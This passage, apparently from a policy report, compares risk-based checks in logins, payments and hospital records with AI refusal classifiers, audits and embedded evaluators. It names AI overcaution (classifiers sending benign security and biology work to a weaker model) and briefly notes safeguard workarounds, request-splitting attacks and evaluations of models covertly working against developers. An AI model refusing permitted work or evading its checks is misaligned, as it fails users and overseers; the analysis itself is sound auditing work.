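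Bots failed every check that required the user's phone or access to a backup email account. When Google only asked them to name the backup address, they got it right 27% of the time, probably because old data breaches had revealed it. Phishers were more successful because they can ask the victim for the answer.

| Check | Phishing attempts stopped | Honest users who passed on an unfamiliar device and network |
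|---|---|---|
| Tap "Yes" on a phone | 99% | 38% |
| Enter a code from a text message | 96% | 62% |
| Enter a code from a backup email account | 92% | 5% |
| Answer a security question | 93% | 48% |
| Name the backup email address | 68% | 66% |
| Name the phone number on file | 26% | 65% |
| Name the place of the last login | 10% | 77% |

The easiest check for honest users was also the easiest for phishers. Suppose 1,000 suspicious logins come from 900 honest users and 100 phishers. At the rates in the table, a text message code would stop 96 phishers, but 342 honest users would fail it, skip it or give up. Asking where the user last logged in would stop only 10 phishers and would still stop 207 honest users.

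Security questions did well against phishers, who got 78% of their answers wrong. Doerfler and colleagues think this is because victims couldn't remember the answers to give them. Honest users forget too, and about a quarter of those who tried to answer got it wrong.

The phone prompt probably worked better than the text message because it shows the type and location of the device that is logging in. A victim on a fake site may notice from the prompt that the login comes from another country, whereas a text message gives her only a code to type.

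The percentages slightly overstate how well the checks work, because they count an attacker who skips one check to try another as stopped. On a per-account basis, Google kept out 92% of phishing attacks and over 99.99% of bots. But a phisher who got in once faced no check on later visits, because the system then treated that attacker's logins as familiar.

Attackers who had chosen their victim were harder to stop. Text message codes blocked 76% of their attempts and phone prompts blocked 90%. Some got in only after as many as nine checks. Hardware keys stopped these attackers every time, but they faced one only twice. Google's *New research* (2019) estimates that one user in a million faces this level of risk, from criminals who charge about $750 to break into an account.

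### Half a minute, or a week

A step-up check takes half a minute only if the user has what the check requires. In one experiment, Google gave checks to 300,000 people who were logging in from familiar devices or networks. Google reports that 38% didn't have their phone with them and 34% couldn't recall their backup email address. Among those who entered a text message code, 98% got it right, so the code itself was rarely the problem. A "Skip" button appeared after five seconds, and some people with a phone nearby must have skipped the check. The experiment therefore overstates how many people would fail if they had no other way to log in.

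On unfamiliar devices, where Google does require checks, only 48% of challenged sign-ins succeeded in the same session. Within a week, 97% of the users had got in, about the same as the 96% among people who only had to enter a password. Doerfler and colleagues conclude that the checks rarely lock anyone out permanently. That seems right, but a week without email could make someone miss a job offer or a flight. Some of the people who failed may have been hijackers, so the success rates for honest users are probably somewhat higher.

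Google picks the strongest check that the account's owner should be able to pass, which limits the harm both from letting attackers in and from locking owners out. Failing that check doesn't unlock an easier kind, because an attacker could then fail the phone prompt on purpose to get the question about location. But an owner who has lost her phone can't move to an easier kind either, and may have to find a device or network she has used before.

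### Do people mind being checked?

In *Verify It's You*, Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono compared risk-based checks with ordinary two-factor login in a laboratory study of 65 people. Participants used a file storage website for about an hour, logging in seven times on three devices in two rooms, one furnished like an office and one like a living room or hotel room. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups, which differed only in when the site asked for a code sent to their email.

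| Group | Extra checks in seven logins | Median usability score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Password only | 0 | Above 80 |
| Check in a new location | 1 | Above 80 |
| Check on a new device | 2 | Above 80 |
| Two-factor login | 7 | 76 |

Participants generally found the risk-based checks less annoying and less tiring than two-factor login, and felt safer with them than with a password alone. But only the new-device version scored significantly better than two-factor login on overall usability. Each group had about 16 people, too few to reliably detect a real difference between the other version and two-factor login.

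Most people also log in far less often than seven times an hour, so the experiment probably exaggerates how tiresome two-factor login is. The participants had brought whatever they needed to read their email, so they avoided the main difficulty that Google's users faced.

Fewer checks annoy people less, but the two studies together suggest that people who seldom see a check may be unprepared for it. Google's two-factor users expected a check every time, and 88% of them signed in within the same session, compared with 48% of users who were checked only occasionally. Two-factor users had also chosen the extra security and were on familiar devices, so habit explains only part of the gap. Still, an operator that checks people once a year should probably make sure beforehand that it has their current phone number.

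### Payments declined by mistake

A wrongly declined payment is harder to count than a failed login. The shopper may pay with another card or give up, and either way, the bank that declined the payment sees nothing more. The shop may lose the sale and the customer. Fraud statistics count the payments that thieves completed, not the honest customers a bank turned away, so a bank can improve its record by declining more payments.

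Stripe can estimate how many honest payments it blocks by approving a random sample of suspicious ones. In Manapat's invented example, 100,000 payments score above the threshold, and the company approves 5,000 of them at random. Of those 5,000, 1,000 are honest. Since the sample is one in 20, about 20,000 of the 100,000 payments are honest, and the company blocks about 19,000 of them.

Milder responses would save some of these sales. The bank can ask for a second proof of identity, or the shop can accept the payment but hold the television for a day while someone checks the order. The hold makes an honest buyer wait a day, but it gives the cardholder time to report a theft before the shop loses the goods.

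### Opening the record first and explaining later

Waiting for more proof could kill a patient, so hospitals often let staff approve their own access. A doctor who needs the record of a patient outside her usual work can "break the glass", or override the block. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021), citing Norway's code of conduct for health care, says the hospital must then check such access for abuse and treat clear misuse as a data breach.

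In *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, Hystad (2014) writes that other safety-critical systems, such as those for air traffic and nuclear plants, usually refuse access when in doubt, while health care allows it. The health care rule resembles McGraw's plan for soldiers, in which need can outweigh risk, except that nobody has to confirm the need in advance and the only protection is the review afterward.

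That protection fails if staff override the rules all the time. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on overrides. They concluded that staff used overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. According to Yeng and colleagues, the study found that self-approval tended to be the norm.

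Overrides are almost useless as a warning sign once they become routine. If 50 out of 50,000 overrides were snooping, a reviewer would have to read about 1,000 explanations to find each case. Reviewing every access is even less realistic. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that the University of Michigan's health system logged over four million accesses in one week. At a minute each, checking them would take about 1,700 full-time staff. Hospitals instead tend to investigate complaints and monitor access to famous patients' records, which leaves other patients with little protection.

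In Norway, Hystad surveyed hospital staff and system managers and took reports from a hospital database. He found that staff still needed overrides extensively to keep patients safe, and that nobody systematically followed up the long logs they produced. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national auditor, reached a similar conclusion about four hospital trusts at around the same time. In two of them, employees had lent each other their passwords, which undermines even a careful review because the log then names the wrong person.

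Newer proposals are meant to make each override less dangerous. In *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026), an emergency request produces a signed digital permit that specifies what the doctor may see and for how long. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) recommends that several people approve emergency access to company systems, and that every use immediately alert the security team. Requiring several approvals makes sense when a server fails, but much less sense when a patient's heart stops. A time limit would work in both cases.

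Staff override so often because patients and their carers move between departments in ways that fixed rules don't anticipate, and neither proposal deals with this. Røstad's *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) recommends that access follow the actual process of care. If the ordinary rules gave everyone treating a patient access, overrides could become rare enough to review. Hystad's respondents also wanted overrides to be easier to use, which would help in an emergency but would add to logs that nobody was reading.

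### How often Fable falls back

Anthropic usually responds to a doubtful request by providing a weaker service. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

An average like this can hide how unevenly fallbacks are spread. Suppose 1,000 people each have one session a day, and 5% of sessions involve a fallback. Each person might have one every 20 days, or 50 people might have one every day while the other 950 never do. The early complaints suggest something closer to the second pattern. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had sent his routine work, including incident response and basic forensics, to the weaker model. In July, Anthropic listed incident response as benign and said that any blocks on benign work were likely to be false positives. Biologists were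 affected more, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost their entire subject.

The record since then is mixed but has mostly improved.

| 2026 | Change | Reported effect on honest users |
|---|---|---|
| June | Launch of Fable 5 | Fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions |
| July | New hacking classifier | More flags on harmless coding and debugging |
| August | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing |
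| By October | Launch of Fable 5.1 | 60% fewer false positives from the hacking safeguards |

The July setback came after researchers found a way around one of the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the repair would flag more benign requests, so part of the later 60% improvement may have come from reversing that increase. It can't all have come from that, because Anthropic also says that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5.

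### What these percentages leave out

The summary of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 announcement describes the 60% figure as a reduction in false positives, but the details describe it as a reduction in interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Some of those interventions disappeared because Anthropic now allows people to search for software flaws. This policy change benefits users, but it doesn't show that the classifier makes fewer mistakes. If 30 of every 100 earlier interventions had concerned such searches, a drop from 100 to 40 would mean that the rest fell by 43%, from 70 to 40.

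The 85% figure is similarly ambiguous. In August, Anthropic applied it to all biology-related fallbacks, but the Fable 5.1 announcement applies it only to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Either way, someone asking about lab results should notice a big difference, while a virologist or toxicologist still gets the weaker model.

Anthropic may also charge the virologist for a refusal. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, it charges for biology requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything. It says biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, but a flag on a legitimate virology question counts as correct, so those rates don't show how often virologists pay for refusals. If a classifier interrupts an answer partway, the user pays for the part already written.

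The most important omission is how often the classifiers miss harmful requests. Anthropic could eliminate fallbacks by turning the classifiers off, so a reduction is good news only if the safeguards still catch about as many dangerous requests as before. The company says it checked that the retrained biology classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but it gives no percentage.

Anthropic publishes some tests of its hacking safeguards. At launch, one outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single requests. That result is reassuring about those requests, but it predates the later changes and can't measure how much harm gets through in ordinary use. Anthropic could run the same dangerous test requests before and after each update and publish both results, which would show whether fewer interruptions for users came with weaker protection.

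### Getting back in after a mistake

An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can get the full service back through Persona's selfie or document check. Until then, she can still use the product but can't access some material. That makes the teenage version a reasonable default when the evidence is uncertain, as long as the check works for most adults. Someone who has no suitable document, or doesn't want to show her face to another company, may stay in the teenage version indefinitely.

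Proving adulthood is harder for a teenager, who needs an adult's face or document to pass. But the clearance is attached to the account, so a teenager who borrows a parent's verified account gets the adult version without any check.

A person whose request is wrongly flagged by Claude's classifiers has fewer options. She can report the mistake, which may improve a later version of the classifier but won't get her next request approved. Security professionals and life scientists can apply for verified access. A student whose harmless question looks dangerous has no credentials, and has to reword the question or accept the weaker model's answer.

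Google's study measured how many people got back into their accounts and how long it took. Without similar figures for ChatGPT, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether most adults wrongly given the restricted service recover the full one quickly or give up.

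## How risk-scoring systems are audited

Google chose to publish figures on how its login checks perform, but most operators keep theirs private. Outsiders who want to know how well a risk score works have to test the system themselves, rely on a regulator, or use a legal right to an explanation.

| Kind of audit | What the auditor sees | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test | Visible responses to test accounts | Which signals change the response | Silent reactions and real attacks |
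| Outcome rule | Fraud totals | Losses as a share of payments | Honest customers turned away |
| Model review | Data, design and test results | Whether the model is sound and well used | Systems outside the definition of a model |
| Individual rights | One person's data and an explanation | Whether one decision was justified | Patterns across many people |

### Testing from outside

In *Is This Really You?*, Wiefling and colleagues worked out parts of the secret login rules at eight large services. They invented 28 people, each with a separate computer and internet address in Cologne, and opened accounts for them. After Facebook suspended six accounts, 204 were left for testing. Software that imitated human typing and browsing ran 20 sessions per person to give each service a record of normal use before the researchers changed anything.

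In one experiment they changed only the internet address, moving it further and further from Cologne.

| Service | Nearest new address that led to a request for more proof |
|---|---|
| GOG.com | The same building |
| Google, Amazon, LinkedIn | Paris |
| Facebook, Steam, Twitch, iCloud | None, even from Oregon |

The main experiment covered all 31 combinations of changes to the address, browser, language, login time and screen size. It used an address change just below the level that had triggered a check. At LinkedIn, no single change had any effect, but the new address combined with any other change led to a request for a code. An auditor who changed one signal at a time would have concluded that LinkedIn reacted only to distant addresses. Google emailed an alert when the address, browser or screen size changed, and asked for more proof only after at least three changes.

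Steam, Twitch and iCloud never asked for more proof of identity. They may not have scored logins at all, or they may have used other signals or quietly warned their staff, and an outside tester can't tell which. At Facebook, the checks appeared on only two accounts, so the researchers suspected that Facebook protected only certain users. The researchers tried each combination only once or twice, which is enough to find a fixed rule but not to estimate how often a variable one applies.

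The most useful discovery was a flaw outside the score. Facebook's request for a code displayed the user's full phone number, so an attacker with the password could call the user and talk her into reading out the code. Facebook fixed this within two days of being told. It had apparently missed the problem until outsiders went through the process as an attacker would.

### Judging a provider by its losses

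A regulator can ignore how a score works and look at the results. The EU does this in Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which lets payment providers with low fraud rates skip the second proof of identity for some remote payments. The provider must analyze each payment in real time and find no warning signs, such as malware or an abnormal location. Its overall fraud rate must also be at or below a limit that depends on the payment's size.

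| Payment size | Fraud limit, remote card payments | Fraud limit, remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| Up to €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| Up to €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.05% can skip the second proof of identity for a €200 card payment but not for a €400 one. This exemption never applies above €500.

The card limits are close to those the cost formula for payments would give. If fraud is spread evenly, a provider at the limit loses an average of 13 cents on a €100 payment and 15 cents on a €250 one. A half-minute check takes about 17 cents' worth of the customer's time, so skipping it roughly breaks even. The limit for €500 payments is stricter, with an average loss of 5 cents, and the limits for transfers are stricter still.

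The provider calculates its fraud rate every quarter by dividing the value of fraudulent remote payments by the value of all remote payments of the same type. At least once a year, an auditor has to check the method, the model and the reported rates. The provider's own staff can do this if they are operationally independent, but an external auditor must do it in the first year and at least every three years after that.

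If the rate goes above a limit, the provider must tell its regulator immediately. After two consecutive quarters above the limit, it must stop using the exemption for payments of that size. It can start again once the rate has been back within the limit for a quarter and it has notified the regulator.

This rule is unusually clear because it gives the provider a number to meet and a definite penalty for missing it. But the rate covers all remote payments, including those that went through a second proof. Suppose 90% of a provider's card payments by value get the second proof and have a fraud rate of 0.02%, while the exempt 10% have a rate of 0.4%. The combined rate is 0.058%, which is within the limit for €250 payments, even though fraud is 20 times as common among the exempt ones. The rule also doesn't count honest payments that the provider declined. Because fraud reports arrive late, the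 latest quarter can look better than it was.

The figures may change, because the EU's legislators reached a provisional agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. The European Commission's original proposal kept risk as a ground for exemption and left the details to new technical standards that the EBA would draft. Under the agreement, providers would have to refund customers tricked by someone posing as the provider, which would give banks a reason to stop more of the scams that a second proof doesn't prevent.

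### Reviewing the model

US bank supervisors examine the model itself. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announces that in April 2026 three agencies replaced guidance from 2011. The new guidance covers whether a model's design makes sense, how its predictions compare with what happened, and who is responsible for it. Reviewers inside a bank can see the training data, assumptions and test results, which outside testers don't see.

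It also calls for "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve describes as critical analysis by objective experts who get the model changed where necessary. Banks should also consider the combined risk of all their models, since several can fail at once if they share data or assumptions. For example, a bank's login score and payment score might both rely on the same device fingerprint. A thief who copied it would get past two defenses that look independent, and reviewers who examined each model separately could easily miss this.

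The guidance has little force. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the OCC, the agency that supervises national banks, states that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for not following the guidance. The OCC expects it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. KPMG (2026) points out that supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

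The guidance also leaves out much of what a modern fraud system contains. A fixed rule counts as a model only if it rests on statistical, economic or financial theory. A review could therefore cover a bank's learned fraud score and skip the handwritten rules that block payments before the score is calculated. The agencies also exclude generative AI and AI agents, which they consider too new and fast-changing. That is understandable for a document meant to last for years, but reviewers have the least experience with these models. The agencies plan to ask for public comment on how banks use AI.

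### The rights of the person scored

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the person being scored some rights. Under Article 22, she has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with her explicit consent. If the exception is a contract or her consent, she can still demand that a person review the decision, and she can contest it. Another article entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

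In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA wouldn't tell her how it had weighted her data. Companies that only calculate scores had argued that they made no decisions. If the court had accepted this, the woman would have had no one to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would say that the bank had decided, and the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

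The ruling matters for any system that uses scores bought from another company. A shop that automatically rejects every customer above an outside firm's fraud threshold is in much the same position as the bank, if the rejection affects the customer seriously enough.

In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of a woman whom an Austrian phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of how the system had actually used her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, a court or regulator has to see it and weigh the person's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

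Like the test at LinkedIn, an explanation of that kind changes one fact and keeps everything else the same. It is much more useful to an ordinary person than a list of weights. An attacker would also want it, so the court's willingness to weigh secrecy case by case seems sensible for fraud scores.

These rights don't cover most of the decisions in a risk-scoring system. Being asked for a login code is hardly a significant effect, and neither is having a chatbot refuse one question. Losing a bank account is a stronger case, and losing an AI service that someone needs for work might be too, but neither ruling dealt with those situations.

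### Unequal errors

An explanation given to one person can't show whether a system makes more mistakes about people like her. The best-known evidence comes from criminal justice. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organization ProPublica studied COMPAS, a score that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. Over two years, it followed more than 7,000 people who had been arrested in one Florida county.

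| Error | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't reoffend, but had been rated higher risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Reoffended, but had been rated low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |

The company behind COMPAS replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims can be true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why, and the reason follows from the formula for precision. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of harmful cases caught and *P* for precision, the false positive rate is

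*f* = *d* × [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *P*) / *P*]

If *d* and *P* are the same for two groups but *b* is higher in one of them, *f* must also be higher in that group. Suppose two countries have 100,000 users each, with 100 fraudsters in the first and 200 in the second. In both countries, a detector catches 80% of the fraudsters, and half the users it flags are fraudsters. It then wrongly flags 80 honest users in the first country and 160 in the second. An honest user in the second country is about twice as likely to be flagged, only because fraud is more common there.

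So an auditor who reports that a score is "fair" has to specify which rate is equal. For a security check, the false positive rate seems the most important, because it measures how often the check burdens honest users. Not every gap between groups is due to the arithmetic, however. A system may have worse data about one group, as with the people in Myanmar whose accounts all came from the same phone shops, and an operator can fix that.

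The extra checks can also work less well for some groups than for others. In 2019 NIST tested software that compares two photographs of faces, as many identity checks do. Many of the programs were between 10 and 100 times more likely to mistake one person for another if the people were Asian or African American than if they were white. In an identity check, this error makes people in those groups easier to impersonate. Newer software may do better, but users can't tell whether it does if the operator reports only an average error rate.

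### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Previously, evaluators mostly tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, and that some arise long before release. This also applies to refusals, since the response a user gets depends on classifiers, account checks and staff decisions that a test of the model alone doesn't cover.

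Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings but can redact certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories. The company compares them to bank examiners who work full-time inside a bank, but unlike those examiners, METR has no legal powers and is there at Anthropic's invitation.

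METR's first report from this arrangement appeared in November and covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

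The terms of the previous arrangement looked much weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. The two reviews covered different subjects, but deeper access probably lets an evaluator learn more of what a company won't publish. The evaluator's conclusions are then better informed, but the public has to take more of them on trust.

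OpenAI announced its own version on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organizations.

| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Misbehavior during a large training run, and a planned test of the systems that monitor models |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior |
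| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

The terms of embedded audits vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026), but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff get six weeks and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full results.

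In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The critics are right that this falls short of the promise, though it is still much more access than outside testers of login systems ever get.

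None of the four subjects covers how refusals vary between users. An embedded assessor would be well placed to study that, because she could see how many harmful requests the classifiers miss and could ask for test accounts with verified status.

### Which model gave the answer?

When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, outside evaluators had the even more basic problem that they often couldn't tell whether an answer came from Fable or Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, explains that Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer. Through the API, a flagged question might get no answer.

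Evaluators therefore had to decide how to score the questions that Fable refused. Vals AI, a testing company, published two scores for Fable on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable scored 93.18%, the second-best result, when Opus answered the questions that Fable's classifiers had flagged, and 55.56%, which ranked 94th, when every refusal counted as a failure. If both scores come from the same run, Opus correctly answered about 38% of the questions.

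The same choice lowered the score on Vals AI's overall index, which covers economically useful tasks, only from 75.14% to 74.92%. An average over many subjects can hide the effect of a safeguard that makes the model nearly useless in one of them.

Dropping the flagged questions creates a different problem, because the remaining ones may be harder or easier than those dropped. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards affected about 35% of tasks. Of the tasks Fable handled alone, it passed 22.8%, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This comparison is fair for those tasks, but it may not hold for the ones the classifiers flagged.

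Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, which is meant to help detect attackers, also kept out an evaluator. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, didn't run its verified tests because the rule would have left the foundation's secret questions on the company's servers.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that no single score is enough, because a test without the classifiers measures a model the public can't use, and a test with them is out of date as soon as Anthropic adjusts them. It is probably best to report both scores for each subject, along with the share of questions flagged and the test date.

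### Changing one piece of context

None of those tests would show whether a model treats two users differently. An auditor can test for this by borrowing the method from the login study. She keeps the request the same, changes one fact about the user or the conversation, and counts how often the response changes. Linder and colleagues did this on a very small scale, giving three models the same request with two different introductions.

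Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 borderline questions about computer security. She sends each one twice, once alone and once with a sentence claiming that the user works in a hospital's IT department.

| | Answered with the claim | Refused with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Answered without the claim** | 700 | 20 |
| **Refused without the claim** | 100 | 180 |

The claim changed the response to 120 questions, or 12%. But a model's response to the same question can vary, so the auditor also needs to send identical questions twice. If the response differs for 4% of them, she should expect about 40 changes by chance, 20 in each direction. Chance could then explain all 20 questions that the model refused only with the claim, but only about 20 of the 100 that it answered only with the claim. The other 80 or so are probably due to the claim. She should also record fallback to a weaker model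 separately, or she will count some downgrades as answers.

Counting how often context changes a system's responses doesn't show whether those changes are right. A verified credential should change the response to some requests, but an unverified excuse should never change the response to a request above a hard limit. Some other facts should never matter. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) found that GPT-3.5, when given short biographies of imaginary users, refused requests for forbidden information more often if the user was young, female or Asian American. Even the user's favorite football team affected its refusals. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but reading the company's written policy would not have revealed these differences. Before testing a system, an auditor should therefore write down which facts ought to change the response and in which direction.

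Outside auditors can't create some of the contexts they need to test. They can type that they are doctors, but only the developer can give them an account with a doctor's verified status or a year of clean history. Testing also affects the account, since hundreds of borderline questions look like an attack and may get it suspended. The login researchers needed many separate accounts partly for this reason, and still lost some. A developer that wanted such audits could provide test accounts and exempt them from suspension, as long as the auditor couldn't use them to get real help with an attack.

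### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the auditor tests a hard limit by sending forbidden requests with a claim that the user is a doctor, and the model refuses every time. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

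(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 0.1%. A single failure would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%. A few trials prove little. By the exact formula, used for small numbers, one clean trial is compatible with a failure rate of 95%.

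The result holds only for the context tested. A model that refuses 3,000 self-described doctors may still comply with a self-described police officer, or with a self-described doctor late in a long conversation. As the LinkedIn result showed, two facts can also matter in combination even if neither matters alone.

| Contexts tested | Clean trials needed to show under 0.1% in each |
|---|---|
| One | 3,000 |
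| Every combination of five yes-or-no facts (32) | 96,000 |
| Every combination of ten yes-or-no facts (1,024) | About 3.1 million |

If she instead spread 3,000 trials evenly over the 32 combinations, each would get about 94, and she could claim only that any one combination's failure rate is under about 3.2%. She could still claim that the average across all 32 is under 0.1%, but one combination that failed 2% of the time would barely affect that average, and an attacker would need to find only that one.

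The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand rewordings of 30 requests provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent trials, because a model that refuses one version will usually refuse the next. The bound applies only to the kind of requests in the sample. Attackers keep searching for requests that work instead of picking them at random, so a determined attacker's success rate may be much higher than 0.1%.

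Finally, the count of clean trials starts again whenever the developer changes the system. Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards at least three times between June and October 2026, so 3,000 clean trials from June would have been weak evidence about the model people were using in October.

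## Which lessons carry over to AI refusals

An AI developer might copy six practices from the systems that control logins, payments and access to classified documents. None carries over unchanged, mainly because the developer rarely finds out what people do with its model's answers.

| Lesson | Does it carry over? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Weight signals by how costly they are to fake | Yes | The developer has to check facts outside the conversation |
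| Keep a hard limit that no context can lift | Yes, and it matters more | A classifier has to recognize the danger, because requests carry no marking |
| Make permission narrow, temporary and off by default | Yes | Permission should cover a particular job as well as a person and a model |
| Count risk across requests | Partly | The system has to read requests together, because adding up scores isn't enough |
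| Prefer a check to a refusal | Partly | The check has to reveal something about the user's purpose as well as her identity |
| Measure errors for each context | Partly | Planted test requests have to stand in for missing reports of harm |

### Signals that are costly to fake

Almost everything in a conversation is as easy to fake as the browser details that login thieves copy. Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that AI safety systems infer a user's situation from what she typed, which an attacker can invent. For example, a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize could be innocent or dangerous.

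Wybitul proposes sorting sensitive topics into categories and deciding what proof, if any, each one requires. Basic biology would need no proof, moderately risky laboratory methods would need an identity check, and the question about surface proteins would need a biosafety certificate. Identity checks cost less than $2 per user, and Wybitul expects them mainly to deter people and to leave a trail for investigators.

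The cost of faking a signal matters only relative to what the attacker gains. A signal that costs a thief $20 to fake is good enough to protect a shopping account worth $10, but it gives almost no protection against someone seeking a biological weapon. So the required signal should be harder to fake when the possible harm is greater, which is roughly how Wybitul's categories work.

### A hard limit

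*BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions about biological risks, comes with a recommended policy much like the military schemes with two boundaries. Under this policy, models should refuse one category of content to nearly everyone, and verified scientists should have access to another category if their institutions oversee them. Even for these scientists, the policy would keep restrictions on high-consequence select agents, which are dangerous pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates.

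The policy also recommends removing the most restricted content from the model's training data. The military schemes had no equivalent, because an archive has to hold the documents it protects. This limit doesn't depend on a classifier recognizing a disguised request, but a capable model may be able to work out some of the missing knowledge from the remaining data. Removing knowledge after training is even harder. According to Wybitul, this is difficult to do without side effects, and many methods only hide the knowledge.

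Someone also has to decide which knowledge falls above the limit. Wybitul takes encouragement from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves. But some dangerous projects may consist entirely of steps that honest scientists also need, and any hard limit that stopped such a project would also stop those scientists' work.

### Narrow, temporary and off by default

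The trusted access programmes already follow much of this lesson. After Anthropic approves a company, an administrator usually has to assign the extra access to a particular workspace or role. API keys, where a tier allows them, must expire within seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. Approval covers only work on the company's own systems, and the company must apply separately for each service it sells to customers. OpenAI likewise forbids companies from building Daybreak access into products for their customers.

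Access also narrows as models become more dangerous. In September 2026 OpenAI announced Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for hacking ability. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

But these permissions are still broader than the work requires. A tester hired to examine one website over two weeks needs help with only that website, and only for those two weeks. Approval for a whole category of work lets her, or a thief using her account, ask for help against other targets too. A narrower permission would name the client's systems and end with the contract. Software could enforce the limit on targets for an AI agent by blocking connections to any other address. It couldn't control where someone uses written instructions, which work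 just as well against someone else's website.

### Counting risk across requests

In the Chinese-linked hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, the attackers split their work into pieces. Linder and colleagues conclude from this case that judging requests one at a time is necessary but not sufficient.

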